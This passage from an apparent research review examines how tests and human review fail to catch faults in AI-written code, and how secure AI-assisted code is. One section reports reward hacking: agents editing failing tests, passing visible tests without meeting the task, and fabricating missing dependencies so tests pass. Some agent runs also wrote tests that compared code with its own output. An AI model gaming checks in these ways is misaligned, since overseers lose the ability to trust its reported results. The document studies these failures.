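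These calculations assume that the test author hasn't seen the code. An author who copied every expected result from the code would miss every fault, so the full 7.6% would escape. Writing expectations first can prevent this copying, but it can't remove difficulties in the task that affect both the code and the tests.

### People who made the same mistakes

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports an experiment in which 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that used radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated tests. The researchers then ran the programs on a million simulated cases and compared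 their outputs with those of a reference program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed in under 1% of cases. But in 1,255 cases two or more programs failed together, whereas the researchers' statistics imply that independent failures would have produced about 126 such cases. In two cases, eight programs failed together.

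Some of the shared mistakes are easy to understand. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision that the program used. Other students, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle between them could be zero but forgot that it could also be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson attributed these errors to gaps in the students' knowledge of numerical analysis and geometry, not to the specification. The shared faults they analyzed all occurred at both universities, so bad habits picked up at one university are unlikely to explain them.

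About half of the faults involved more than one program. The proportion may be lower among all the mistakes programmers make, because Knight and Leveson suggest that compilers and ordinary testing may catch individual slips and leave behind the misconceptions that many people have in common. If so, the faults that survive until review come from the misconceptions a reviewer is most likely to share.

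Algirdas Avizienis, who promoted N-version programming at UCLA, and several of his former students disputed the result. They blamed a casual development process, student programmers and too little testing. They also cited their own study of six programs, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and that the UCLA study had not tested for this. They added that the study's 64-page specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ.

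The reply is one side's account of a bitter argument, but it cites strong outside evidence. A group led by a NASA researcher, which included one of the critics, analyzed 20 programs from a development process much like UCLA's and also rejected independence. The critics were right that the size of the effect in one student exercise may not carry over to professional work, but Knight and Leveson had already said so in their original paper.

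Littlewood and colleagues point out that combining programs still helped in the experiment. Taking the majority answer from three of them was on average about ten times as reliable as using a single program, though some combinations were less reliable than some single programs. The dispute has become relevant again because AI has made extra versions easy to produce, and Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) describes people experimenting with many implementations of the same specification.

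None of the 27 students wrote tests for someone else's code, so the experiment applies to tests only by analogy. Knight and Leveson draw that analogy in their reply, citing a study of eight programs in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused joint failures. They reason that people who construct test data will probably make the same errors as programmers.

### Checking in two different ways

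Some evidence supports the hopeful case of negative covariance. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000), in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, used data from an experiment on railway signaling programs. Researchers planted eight faults in each of two programs, then had 27 students look for them by reading the code and 36 others by running tests. Readers and testers had trouble with different faults. For example, 94% of testers but 15% of readers missed one fault in the second program, while 81% of readers but 28% of testers missed another.

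In that program, the average reader missed 44% of the faults and the average tester 49%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester would both miss 21.7%, but the fault-by-fault figures give 17.9%. They give 25.3% for two readers and 32.9% for two testers. In the first program, the result for a reader and a tester was almost exactly what independence would give. The figures for pairs are calculated from individual results, because the students didn't work in pairs.

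This is a good reason to read the code after running the tests, since each method can find faults the other misses. But the researchers had planted the faults, so the experiment measured the overlap between two ways of finding them. It didn't measure how far a checker's blind spots overlap with the mistakes of whoever wrote the code, so it doesn't show how a person can avoid sharing an AI's mistakes.

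### Tests written after faulty code

Language models allow much larger studies of the errors that code and tests share, because a researcher can ask the same model to write tests with and without the code in view. *On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) did this with five models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 3.3 (70B), DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-5-mini. The tasks came from three public collections of Python problems: HumanEval+ (164 problems), MBPP (974 introductory problems) and BigCodeBench (1,140 harder problems that often require external libraries).

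Each model wrote ten solutions to every task. The researchers discarded solutions that were correct, crashed, or failed more than half of the collection's own tests. For each task, they then kept the remaining solution that failed the fewest tests, so that its faults would be hard to detect.

The main comparison imitated a common way of using a coding assistant. In one condition, the conversation contained the task and then the faulty program, as though the model had just written it, and the user asked for unit tests. In the other, the model received only the task description in a new conversation. A test counted as detecting the fault if it failed on the faulty program and passed on the correct one. Tests written after the faulty code detected 14% of the faults, and tests written without it detected 25%. All five models did better without the code, by between 7.9 percentage points (Llama)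 and 17.7 (GPT-4.1-mini).

A second experiment varied the prompt's contents. Adding the faulty code to the task description lowered detection by 13.2 points on average. Removing the description and leaving only the code changed detection by only another 1.9 points. The models seem to have made little use of the description once they had the code, much like a human reviewer who infers the purpose of a change from the change itself.

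Prompts that asked for more careful work didn't solve the problem. The researchers had the models summarize the code first, reason step by step, or answer questions designed to expose errors in their tests. With each method, the tests' fault detection rate was still 13 to 16 points lower than that of tests written from the task description alone. The number of tests didn't explain the results either. Claude Haiku wrote 7,789 tests when it had to check its own work and 4,374 from the description alone, but the smaller set detected more faults.

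The most likely explanation is that seeing the code led the models to write the wrong expected results, even when they chose inputs that triggered the fault. Konstantinou and colleagues also recorded how often a test used a revealing input, one on which the faulty and correct programs behaved differently, whether or not the test expected the right answer. Tests written from the description alone often had the lowest rate of revealing inputs, yet they detected the most faults. The researchers inferred the explanation from this pattern and did not directly measure whether the expected results were correct.

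A vague description still led to better tests than a description with faulty code. On the MBPP tasks, the researchers used three deliberately weakened versions of each description. Tests written from these versions had a fault detection rate 10.6 to 14.0 points higher, on average, than tests written from the original description and the code.

The benefit came from separating the tests from the code, not from writing them earlier. The faulty programs already existed when the models wrote their tests in a new conversation, as the code does for the blind reviewer. But the separation was incomplete, because the same model wrote both and could misunderstand a task the same way twice. This may be one reason why even the better arrangement missed three quarters of the faults. Another is that the researchers had selected faults that were hard to find, so neither 14% nor 25% is an estimate of how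 many ordinary bugs such tests would catch.

Small Python exercises may not represent work on large projects, but *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* found a similar problem in SciPy, Qiskit and pandas, three widely used Python libraries. It examined tests that models generated from the code in 145 accepted changes to these libraries. Between 8% and 17% of the tests required faulty behavior, while only 2.4% to 4.8% revealed a fault. After several further changes to the libraries, 83% to 91% of the tests that required faulty behavior were still relevant and passing.

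A model may fail to work out the right answer even when the code is hidden. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), researchers gave models an explicit specification and inputs known to trigger the faults. The models' tests still detected at most about 30% of the faults, which the researchers had again chosen for their difficulty.

### Telling an agent to write tests first

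A developer might try to get the same separation by instructing an agent to write its tests before its code. The Thoughtworks article *TDD inside the agent loop* reports a small trial of this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed a small, a medium and a large programming task, sometimes with and sometimes without instructions to follow test-driven development. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, then ranked the programs and their tests without being told how Sonnet had produced them.

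The test-driven programs were no better than the ordinary ones. On the small and medium tasks, Opus usually ranked both ordinary programs above both test-driven ones. On the large task, it ranked the ordinary programs first and last. Mutation scores, which give the share of planted faults that the tests detect, did not differ clearly. For the medium task, the two ordinary programs scored 84.2% and 89.6%, and the four test-driven programs with published scores ranged from 77.3% to 90.2%.

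Test-driven runs used about 8.5 times as many tokens as ordinary runs on the small task, 3.0 times as many on the medium one and 4.9 times as many on the large one. Tokens are the units of text that a model reads and writes, and developers usually pay by the token. The cost probably rose by less than the token count, because the count includes text that the model reread at every step, which is charged at a lower price.

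Some of the test-driven runs produced tests that could not catch errors in the code. The clearest example ran the code to get the "expected" answer and then compared the code's output with it, so the test would pass however wrong the code was. In another test-driven run, the program added a headcount to a dollar total, and one of the agent's own tests required this result. Opus reported similar confusion in programs from ordinary runs and from runs that wrote all their tests first. Separate runs of one model had made the same kind of mistake, much as the students did in 1986.

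The trial does not establish that test-driven development makes no difference to agents. It covered only 18 programs, none of the test-driven runs followed the method perfectly, and Opus chose most of the quality criteria itself. Opus's rankings were also unstable. The author reused the two ordinary programs for the medium task in later rounds, and Opus reversed their order between the first round and the second, so a difference of one or two places in the rankings means little.

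The result still makes sense given the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues. An agent that writes a test and then the code sees the whole task throughout and may already have settled on an interpretation before writing either, so changing the order doesn't give it a second, independent interpretation. After reviewing the session records, Opus suggested another reason, which was that the ordinary runs worked out the whole design, including unusual cases, before writing anything, while the test-driven runs went one test at a time and left out any behavior that had no test. This is only a model's hypothesis about a few runs, but it favors listing all the requirements before writing the first test.

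### Test suites written from specifications

*TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, October 2026) gives much stronger agents a detailed specification and no code. The researchers collected 165 open-source command-line programs and had AI agents write a specification for each, typically more than 5,000 words long. They then created an average of 74 faulty versions of each program, each of which broke a single requirement. Agents had to write a full set of tests from the specification. In separate runs, they had to write the program itself.

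| Model running the agent | Planted faults detected | Tests that accept the correct program | Reference tests that its own program passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 55.5% | 96.1% | 91.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50.1% | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 37.9% | 88.2% | 86.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.7% | 94.4% | 86.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 28.6% | 78.1% | 66.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 19.3% | 74.1% | 65.4% |

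The best agents understood the specifications well enough to write programs that passed over 90% of the reference tests, and nearly all the tests they wrote were correct. Yet the best set of tests missed almost half of the planted faults. A developer who saw hundreds of sensible tests pass could easily overestimate how much the tests had checked.

Sol's tests missed faults mainly because they covered too few cases, not because they expected the wrong output. One specification required a search command to accept several files, and the planted fault made the program ignore the second. Opus wrote a test with two files and caught the fault, but Sol tested only one file and missed it. When the researchers let Sol run the correct program while writing its tests, so it could check the right output for any input, the share of planted faults it detected barely changed, from 37.7% to 38.1%.

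Other tests exercised the right feature but checked too little. One program generated setup scripts for different command shells, and a faulty version produced a script for the wrong shell. Opus's test requested the script but checked only that it was long and mentioned certain commands, so the faulty version passed.

Using several models helped less than expected. Opus alone detected 54% of all the planted faults, and adding the tests by Sol and Gemini raised this to 59%. Based on their individual scores, only about 18% of the faults would have escaped all three models if their misses had been independent, but 41% did. The covariance problem therefore also appears across models from three different companies.

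These scores don't directly predict how many bugs would reach users. The researchers designed most of the planted faults so that only one reference test would detect them, and real bugs are often easier to notice. But the specifications were far better than those most developers have. When the researchers replaced the specifications for 30 of the programs with the developers' own documentation, Sol's detection rate fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

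### Passing the tests without doing the task

So far, the tests have been written after the code or separately from it. A different problem arises when an agent can see the tests while it writes the code. It can then aim to pass them without doing what they are meant to check, for example by editing a failing test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

*SpecBench* (2026) measures how far success on visible tests carries over to the rest of the task. Agents work on 30 large programming projects, each with a specification and visible tests that check features one at a time. Hidden tests use the same features in combination. For a database, the visible tests might check separately that the program can select, join and group records, while a hidden test would require all three in one query. Every model passed essentially all the visible tests on every task, but the pass rate on hidden tests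 was lower, and the gap grew with task complexity.

*SpecBench* calls this difference the "reward hacking gap", but the gap includes honest failures as well as cheating. A program may handle each feature correctly and still have an ordinary bug in how the features interact. *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking. Its experiments showed models up to three tests per problem and hid the rest. A monitor examined each solution alongside both sets of tests to decide whether the model had cheated. The researchers calculated the cheating rate only among solutions that passed the visible tests, because otherwise a model too weak to pass any tests would have a cheating rate of zero.

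*Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) describes a clearer example. Agents had to set up existing software, but some components it needed were missing. In one case, the agent made its own replacement for a missing component, and the tests passed only because of that replacement. Agents did this less often when told not to, but they did not stop entirely.

Hidden tests help because any set of tests covers only a sample of what the code must do. If an agent can't see the tests, its surest way to pass is to meet the requirement in general, so a good result is some evidence of how the code handles untested cases. An agent that can see the tests can fix its errors on the tested cases and leave the rest. The remaining errors are then concentrated in the untested cases, which makes covariance high.

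### Consequences for a person who writes the tests

A person who tests AI-written code should put the most effort into the hardest requirements. In the worked example, halving the share of faults that the tests miss in easy requirements, from 10% to 5%, lowers the escape rate only from 3.76% to 3.68%. Halving the share they miss in hard requirements, from 60% to 30%, lowers it to 1.96%. One way to find the hard requirements is to ask programmers. Those in the 1986 experiment gave very similar answers when the researchers asked which parts had caused them the most trouble. But a person who doesn't know that different angles can have the same cosine won't name angles as a difficulty, so it helps to ask a colleague with different knowledge too.

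The experiments also suggest deciding the expected results before reading the code, then using the code to find more inputs to test. Seeing faulty code seems to have harmed the models' expected results more than their choice of inputs. A reviewer who notices a special branch for totals under ten cents can add a test with nine cents, as long as the expected result comes from the task and not from that branch.

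It is much less certain that seeing the code would hurt a person's work as it did the models'. A model generates each word from the text already in the conversation, including any faulty code. A person can remember a customer's complaint, distrust an odd-looking line, or decide to ignore the code and start again. But people also anchor on what they see, and a tired reviewer might copy an answer that a model would have worked out. The fall from 25% to 14% was measured in five models on short problems, so it does not measure the effect on human reviewers.

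None of these experiments measured the overlap between a person's mistakes and an AI's. It could be smaller than the overlap between two models, because the person may know the business, the users and the reason for the request. But it could also be large, because models learned to program from code that people wrote, and people working separately share many misconceptions. If neither the person nor the AI knows a security rule, for instance, the code will break it and the tests won't check it, whichever is written first.

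## Experiments on the security of code written with AI assistants

Missing safeguards rarely show in ordinary use, so several research teams have measured how often developers leave them out. They gave developers tasks with known pitfalls, let some of them use an AI assistant, and counted the weaknesses in the finished code. The results show how often the finished code was insecure and offer some evidence about why. No team had one group write down its expectations before seeing code, so the results can't show whether reviewing code against such expectations would prevent these weaknesses.

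### How often models write insecure code

Published rates of security flaws in AI-generated code run from about 2% to 70%, largely because researchers gave the models different kinds of task. *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (Klemmer, Horstmann and colleagues, 2024) cites a test in which GitHub Copilot, a widely used assistant, wrote vulnerable code in 40% of security-critical tasks, and a 2023 replication in which the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 37% to 27%. *Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) cites a rate of around 2% for exercises not designed to test security. *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work in which ChatGPT was given tasks that required security APIs, which are libraries of ready-made functions for jobs such as encryption, and misused them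 in about 70% of its programs.

In all of these tests the model worked alone. Only experiments with people can show whether developers would have repaired or rejected the code, or would have written something worse without help.

### Three early experiments

*Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2023) analyzed how 47 people, most of them students, handled five short security tasks in Python, JavaScript and C. Everyone could search the web, and 33 people could also use Codex, an early OpenAI coding model. Those with Codex produced secure solutions less often on four of the five tasks. When encrypting and decrypting a message, 21% of them wrote secure code, compared with 43% of those without Codex. When adding a name to a database, 36% of those with Codex and 7% of those without it left the program open to SQL injection, in which an attacker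 types database commands into a form field.

The statistical evidence is weaker than these gaps suggest. The unaided group had only 14 members, so the 7% was one person. When the researchers pooled the tasks and adjusted for people's backgrounds, the difference between the groups just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.056). In the same analysis, no single task showed a significant difference after they corrected for testing five tasks.

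The results on confidence were more uniform. On every task, people with Codex rated their solutions as more secure, on average, than unaided people rated theirs. Within the Codex group, people with insecure solutions trusted the assistant more than people with secure ones. On a task about restricting file access, their average trust ratings were 4.0 and 1.5, respectively. Some participants checked only whether the code worked. One received insecure code for signing messages, wrote tests for it, and submitted it when the tests passed.

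Sandoval and colleagues had more reassuring results. They gave 58 students two weeks to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, and half of the students received suggestions from a less powerful version of Codex. C programmers manage memory themselves, so a careless programmer can write past the end of the space set aside for a piece of text. The researchers decided in advance to accept the assistant if they could rule out an increase of more than 10% in severe security bugs per line, and they were able to rule this out for functions that compiled.

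The 10% was the largest increase the researchers would tolerate, though some later papers describe it as an increase the experiment measured. The students with AI had fewer severe bugs per line but slightly more per function (2.21 against 2.09). This can happen because longer functions spread the same number of bugs over more lines.

The researchers also traced 564 bugs in the AI group's code. People had written 63% of them, and 36% came from suggestions they had accepted, sometimes with edits. These shares roughly matched the proportions of code that came from people and from the AI. For 17 of the 24 students who ended up with one common memory bug, the bug first appeared in an AI suggestion. When a student wrote the bug first, the AI usually suggested it elsewhere. Mistakes therefore passed both ways between the students and the AI, which makes it hard for either to act as a check on the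 other.

*A User-centered Security Evaluation of Copilot* (Asare, Asokan and Nagappan, 2023) had 25 people, nearly all students, solve one C problem with Copilot and another without it. Each working solution's score was the percentage of listed weaknesses it avoided. On the easier problem, a sign-in function, the median score was 82 with or without Copilot. On the harder one, processing a file of transactions, it was 54 with Copilot and 42 without. That gap is one and a half of the 12 weaknesses on the list, and it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). Across both problems, scores averaged 65.2 with Copilot and 66.3 without.

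### Why the results differ

The type of task probably explains much of the disagreement. Several of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on one choice, such as which cipher to use. If the assistant chooses badly, the person receives complete, plausible code that is insecure. The C problems required many small checks, which both people and models omit. Perry and colleagues also included one C task. It was the only one of their five tasks that showed no sign of harm from the assistant, so the results of the three experiments roughly agree on C.

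Model strength is a less likely explanation, because the worst results came from people using the more capable version of Codex. Differences in scoring matter more. A solution with one serious flaw counts as insecure if researchers grade it as a whole, but it can score over 90 if they award points for each weakness avoided.

Researchers also have to decide what to do with programs that don't work. Asare and colleagues excluded them, which is sensible because nobody would use such a program. But if AI helps weaker programmers finish, a comparison of finished programs compares everyone who had AI with only the stronger programmers who didn't. The AI can then look worse for security because it helped weaker programmers finish.

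In *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, Egli and Balebako (2026) attribute many of the field's conflicting results to inconsistent methods. They propose giving people and models identical instructions, running all the code in the same environment, and checking that it works before judging its security. This would make results easier to compare, though checking first that the code works leaves the problem of unfinished work unresolved.

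Each of the three early experiments was too small to detect a modest effect. Together, they rule out at most the possibility that an assistant from 2022 made every kind of code dramatically less secure.

### A larger experiment with web developers

*The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security* (Jost, Horstmann and colleagues, 2026) tested 159 developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. A third worked without AI, a third used the free version of Google's Gemini, and a third used the paid version. Everyone built a small website in Python where people could register, log in and keep a list of links. The researchers asked all three groups to pay attention to security, then checked the 138 working websites for five weaknesses.

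| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stores passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Allows SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Lets one visitor's text run as code in another's browser | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Fails to check what users enter | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Lets another website send requests in a user's name | 96% | 93% | 96% |

On average, developers without AI avoided 1.81 of the five weaknesses, compared with 2.07 for developers using free Gemini and 2.26 for those using paid Gemini. The differences were not statistically significant. If the AI had any effect, it was probably a small improvement, mainly in how developers stored passwords and queried the database. Perry and colleagues saw the opposite result for SQL injection with Codex.

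The last row of the table, cross-site request forgery, matters more for expectations-first review. In this attack, a person logged in to one website visits another, which causes the browser to send the first site a command, such as "delete this link". More than nine in ten developers in every group left their code open to this attack, including those who had no AI to defer to.

Developers who reported some security experience scored no better than the rest, averaging 1.95 against 2.20. This group included people who had only taken a course. General programming experience correlated weakly with better scores (0.2).

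### Professionals using security libraries

Mousavi and colleagues recruited 44 professional developers through another freelancing site and gave each two Java tasks. Each person did one task with Copilot and the other without AI, though everyone could search the web. The researchers varied the order of the tasks and which one came with Copilot, so 22 people did each task in each condition. They told participants that they would assess the code for both correctness and security.

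One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. A server proves its identity with a certificate, which the program must accept or reject. The other task used OAuth, a system that lets people give a program access to their data without revealing their password. Participants had to complete a desktop program that requests permission to look in a user's Gmail inbox and count the unread messages.

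Copilot helped people produce working code. All 44 connection programs worked, but developers with Copilot finished in 14 minutes on average, compared with 26 for those without it. In the harder OAuth task, 20 of the 22 developers with Copilot produced a working program, compared with 10 of the 22 without it. The average time was 23 minutes with Copilot and 62 without.

The security results were nearly the same with and without Copilot. The researchers checked for known misuses of the two libraries and found at least one in every program they examined.

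| Requirement | Unaided programs that broke it | Copilot programs that broke it |
|---|---|---|
| Connection: insist on a current encryption protocol | 19 of 22 | 18 of 22 |
| Connection: reject untrusted certificates | 2 of 22 | 1 of 22 |
| Connection: check that the certificate names the right server | 22 of 22 | 22 of 22 |
| OAuth: tie Google's reply to the original request | All | All |
| OAuth: verify that the other party really is Google | All | All |
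| OAuth: prove that the program collecting the access code is the one that asked for it | All | All |
| OAuth: encrypt the exchange | 2 programs | None |

The missing server check was enough to make every connection program insecure. Without it, a program may accept a valid certificate that belongs to a different server, so an attacker with such a certificate could intercept the connection.

The finding that no solution was fully secure rests on a strict standard, which hides differences between programs with one flaw and programs with several. The researchers also counted a program as breaking the first requirement if it didn't specify a protocol version, because that might allow an unsafe one. But the counts of each fault lead to much the same conclusion. Copilot may have prevented a few mistakes, but it had no effect on whether people followed the rules that everyone broke.

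For OAuth, the researchers assessed only programs that worked or needed minor repairs. Experienced developers were more likely to produce such programs, so the unaided programs probably came from a stronger group of developers. The unaided programs still broke the same three rules as the programs written with Copilot.

Results for the two rules about certificates depended heavily on the library's defaults. Java's connection library rejects untrusted certificates unless the programmer changes that behavior, which protected developers whether or not they knew the rule, and 41 of the 44 programs were safe in this respect. The library checks the server's name only if the programmer turns the check on, and nobody did.

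### Asking the AI about security

Seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their instructions to Copilot. Five of them copied a phrase from the task description, such as "securely connect to the server". The code they got back still contained one or two of the three connection faults.

Only two people raised security themselves. One waited until the OAuth program worked and then asked Copilot to review it. Copilot recommended safer storage for credentials, among other things, but the developer finished the task without making that change. The other told Copilot to act as a security expert. Copilot's first answer had all three connection faults, including code that accepted any certificate. When the developer asked it to double-check the security, Copilot corrected the certificate fault.

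This suggested that a second request might work better than the first, so the researchers added the instruction "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices" to the 38 conversations they still had. Copilot fixed 13 of 14 cases with a weak or unspecified protocol, as well as the one program that accepted every certificate. It added the missing server check in 42% of cases, and in 45% of the rest it recommended the check without adding it. Nearly a third of the programs missing the check therefore got neither a fix nor a warning.

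The OAuth programs improved much less. Copilot advised developers to protect passwords and access tokens, but every program had broken the same three rules, and Copilot neither fixed nor mentioned those violations. A general request for better security helped when the model easily linked the code to a known rule. Developers still needed to know the other rules, or at least enough to notice that the review had omitted them.

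Copilot was running on GPT-4o, which is now several generations old, and the early experiments used even older models. None of these rates is therefore a fair estimate for the models that developers use in late 2026. A newer model might well add the server check without being asked. However, the unaided results don't depend on any model, and a developer who has never heard of the server check is no better able to notice that a new model's code lacks it.

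### Confidence with and without AI

After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked people whether they believed they had solved it securely. Across the two tasks, people agreed in 31 of 44 cases with Copilot and in 31 of 44 without it. All of these programs were insecure or did not work. People disagreed in three cases with Copilot and in eight without it, but this difference was not statistically significant.

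Overconfidence was therefore common, but the experiment gives little reason to attribute it to the AI. Perry and colleagues, by contrast, found higher confidence among Codex users. Asare and colleagues also found that people felt surer about the harder problem when they had Copilot, although their code for it scored somewhat better too. An assistant may add confidence in some tasks, but it can't be the only cause of overconfidence, since most unaided professionals also believed that their insecure code was secure.

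By contrast, the 27 software professionals whom Klemmer and colleagues interviewed generally distrusted AI suggestions and said they checked them much as they would check a person's code. Both accounts can be accurate, because checking AI-written code as carefully as human code doesn't help if the developer would have missed the same weakness in either.

### Missing knowledge and unused knowledge

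Twenty-two people without Copilot left out the server check, and 96% of the developers without Gemini allowed cross-site request forgery, so deference to an AI can't explain their mistakes. Most of them probably didn't know the rule or didn't realize that it applied. If so, much of the insecure code in the AI groups has the same cause, and having people think before they read the AI's code would not remove it.

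The developers without AI may also have relied on code they saw first, since they could look up examples online. Klemmer and colleagues cite research in which only 17% of relevant posts on the question-and-answer site Stack Overflow contained secure code. The experiments can compare people with and without AI, but neither group worked from expectations formed independently of the code they saw.

*Poisoned ChatGPT Finds Work for Idle Hands* (2023) measured knowledge more directly, by surveying 238 people, mostly computer science students, who had no AI to defer to. More than 80% of them claimed some experience with computer security. The researchers showed them two short pieces of code, said that each contained a vulnerability, and asked which lines were at fault. In one piece, 41% found the mishandled secret key, and in the other, 18.5% found the incorrect use of encryption. Only 8.4% found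 both.

The same paper describes a laboratory experiment with 30 professionals, some of whom used an AI tool that the researchers had secretly rigged to suggest insecure code. For a task that involved encrypting social security numbers, the tool proposed an unsafe method with a fixed key written into the program. Jost and colleagues report that people using a rigged tool were more likely to write insecure code, so a bad suggestion can lead people to do worse than they would have done alone. Developers who wrote their expectations in advance could still miss such a flaw if they didn't know to look for it. For example, the unsafe code would have passed a test that required only that the program encrypt each number and be able to recover it.

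Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *From Preventive to Reactive*, interviewed 15 professional developers about security and then watched 14 of them work with a coding tool running Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least 12 of the 14 didn't mention security in their first instruction, including some who had just discussed the relevant dangers in the interview. Only two found a security problem that the task hadn't pointed out. One noticed at once that a new page for editing profiles took the user's identity from the incoming request, so anyone could change anyone else's profile. The other asked the AI whether any security concerns remained, and its answer included a type of attack the developer hadn't thought of.

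Bappy and colleagues blame tools that present programming as getting a feature to work and leave security for later, more than they blame developers' ignorance. They had no comparison group, so they can't show that the same people would have thought of security sooner without AI. The setting may also have made people less careful. One developer was satisfied with the result but said it wouldn't have been good enough at work. Still, the observations make it plausible that some failures happen because people don't apply what they know.

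Expectations-first review has a realistic chance of helping in those cases. Writing down who may edit a profile could easily bring the missing permission check to mind. It can't bring to mind a rule that the person never learned, as a simple calculation shows:

share who catch the fault = share who know the rule × share of those who think of it

In an invented example, 30% of reviewers know a rule and half of them would think of it while reading the code, so 15% catch the fault. Writing expectations first could at most double that to 30%, if it made everyone who knew the rule think of it. Nobody has measured either share for AI-written code. For a rule as obscure as some of those in OAuth, the share who know it could be close to zero.

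### Supplying the rules

A reviewer can get past this limit by starting from someone else's list of rules. Two experiments on password storage suggest that such guidance works. *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers' Security Behavior* (Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini, 2025) tested security prompts, warnings and published guidelines in a study of 76 freelance developers, some of whom were given a version of ChatGPT manipulated to offer insecure advice. According to a summary by Bappy and colleagues, developers often trusted the insecure advice, but the prompts and guidelines reduced how much insecure code they used. *The AI tool can't make it any worse* (Yardim, Serafini and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that explicit security instructions could steer developers with AI assistants toward secure solutions.

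Password storage is a favorable case, because the rule is well known and easy to look up. The guidance also has to be specific. Mousavi and colleagues told every participant that security would count, and Jost and colleagues asked everyone to pay attention to it. These reminders led no one to add the server check and at most a few people to prevent cross-site request forgery. A specification with only the requirement "the connection must be secure" would probably do no better.

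A useful checklist entry states the danger and what the program must do about it, as the expectations for a password-reset link did. For the connection task, an entry might read, "If the server presents a valid certificate for a different name, refuse the connection." Someone new to the rule could test for this by setting up a server with the wrong name on its certificate. Without the rule, people are unlikely to write this test, because a program that lacks the check still works with the right server.

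Someone with security expertise has to choose the rules on the list and revise them, because some encryption protocols and methods of protecting passwords that were once standard are now unsafe.

A checklist might also help even if reviewers don't write down their expectations before reading the code. A reviewer could go through it after reading the code, or a developer could give it to the AI with the task. A fair test of expectations-first review would therefore have to give every reviewer the same checklist.

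## Experiments on how people review AI-written code

When people only judge code, researchers can show everyone the same program and vary one thing around it, such as an AI's comments or a label naming an AI as the author. This makes it easier to tell whether something people saw first changed what they looked at, accepted or missed. So far, the experiments have produced more evidence about attention and acceptance than about missed faults.

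### Starting from an AI's review

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, had 29 developers review small Java or Python programs, such as a stopwatch or a number-base converter. The programs were not AI-written, and the researchers planted 48 problems in them. They compared 24 reviews in each of three conditions. In the first, developers worked alone. In the second, they started from a GPT-4 review and could keep, edit or delete its comments and add their own. In the third, they started from a complete list of the planted problems, which the researchers had compiled but presented as the work of an AI.

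| | Working alone | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issues reported, on average | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted problems reported, median | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

Developers kept an average of 89% of the points in GPT-4's reviews. This is probably an average of each review's percentage, since they kept 7.1 of the 8.8 points they each received, or about 81%. Their final reviews raised more issues than those of developers working alone, but did not identify more of the planted problems. GPT-4 had already listed an average of 42% of the planted problems, so the developers added few that it had missed.

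Developers who started from GPT-4's review also tended to comment on the same places it did. In one Java program, three developers working alone raised eight issues in places that neither of the others had mentioned. Three who started from the review raised only three such issues.

This is the clearest sign of anchoring in code review, because the group working alone shows what similar developers find without first seeing an AI review. If developers with GPT-4's review had kept the 42% of problems it listed and found half of the rest, the same rate as people working alone, they would have reported about 71% instead of 50%.

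Anchoring may not explain the whole shortfall. If GPT-4 found mostly the problems that people also find easily, the remaining ones were harder than average, and even a reviewer who wasn't anchored would have found fewer than half of them. Some of the similarity between reviews is also automatic, since three people who keep the same comment all comment on the same line.

Starting from a list doesn't seem to have stopped people from searching, at least when the list was short and correct. Developers given the complete list reported about 5.6 issues besides the planted ones. Developers working alone found roughly two planted issues each, which leaves about 5.7 others.

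The experiment was also small. The researchers estimated that GPT-4's review had almost no effect on the odds of finding a given planted problem, but the margin of error ranged from roughly halving those odds to doubling them.

Developers kept 89% of GPT-4's points. This doesn't show that they accepted bad advice, because many of the points were valid but minor. Two outside developers rated the severity of the issues from 1 to 3. The planted problems averaged 2.2, the other issues that people found alone averaged 1.8, and GPT-4's other points averaged 1.6. For example, one of GPT-4's minor points was that a method's logic was sound but explanatory comments should be added.

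Only 14 of the 48 planted problems concerned what the code did, so a "high-severity" problem didn't necessarily make a program give wrong answers. The rest were weaknesses such as duplicated code, overly long functions and misleading documentation. In one of the 14, which GPT-4 missed, a converter used base 8 instead of base 16 for hexadecimal numbers. A reviewer who had written down that 255 is FF in hexadecimal could have caught the fault by running the program, which would have returned 377. Writing down expected results helps much less with spotting duplicated code.

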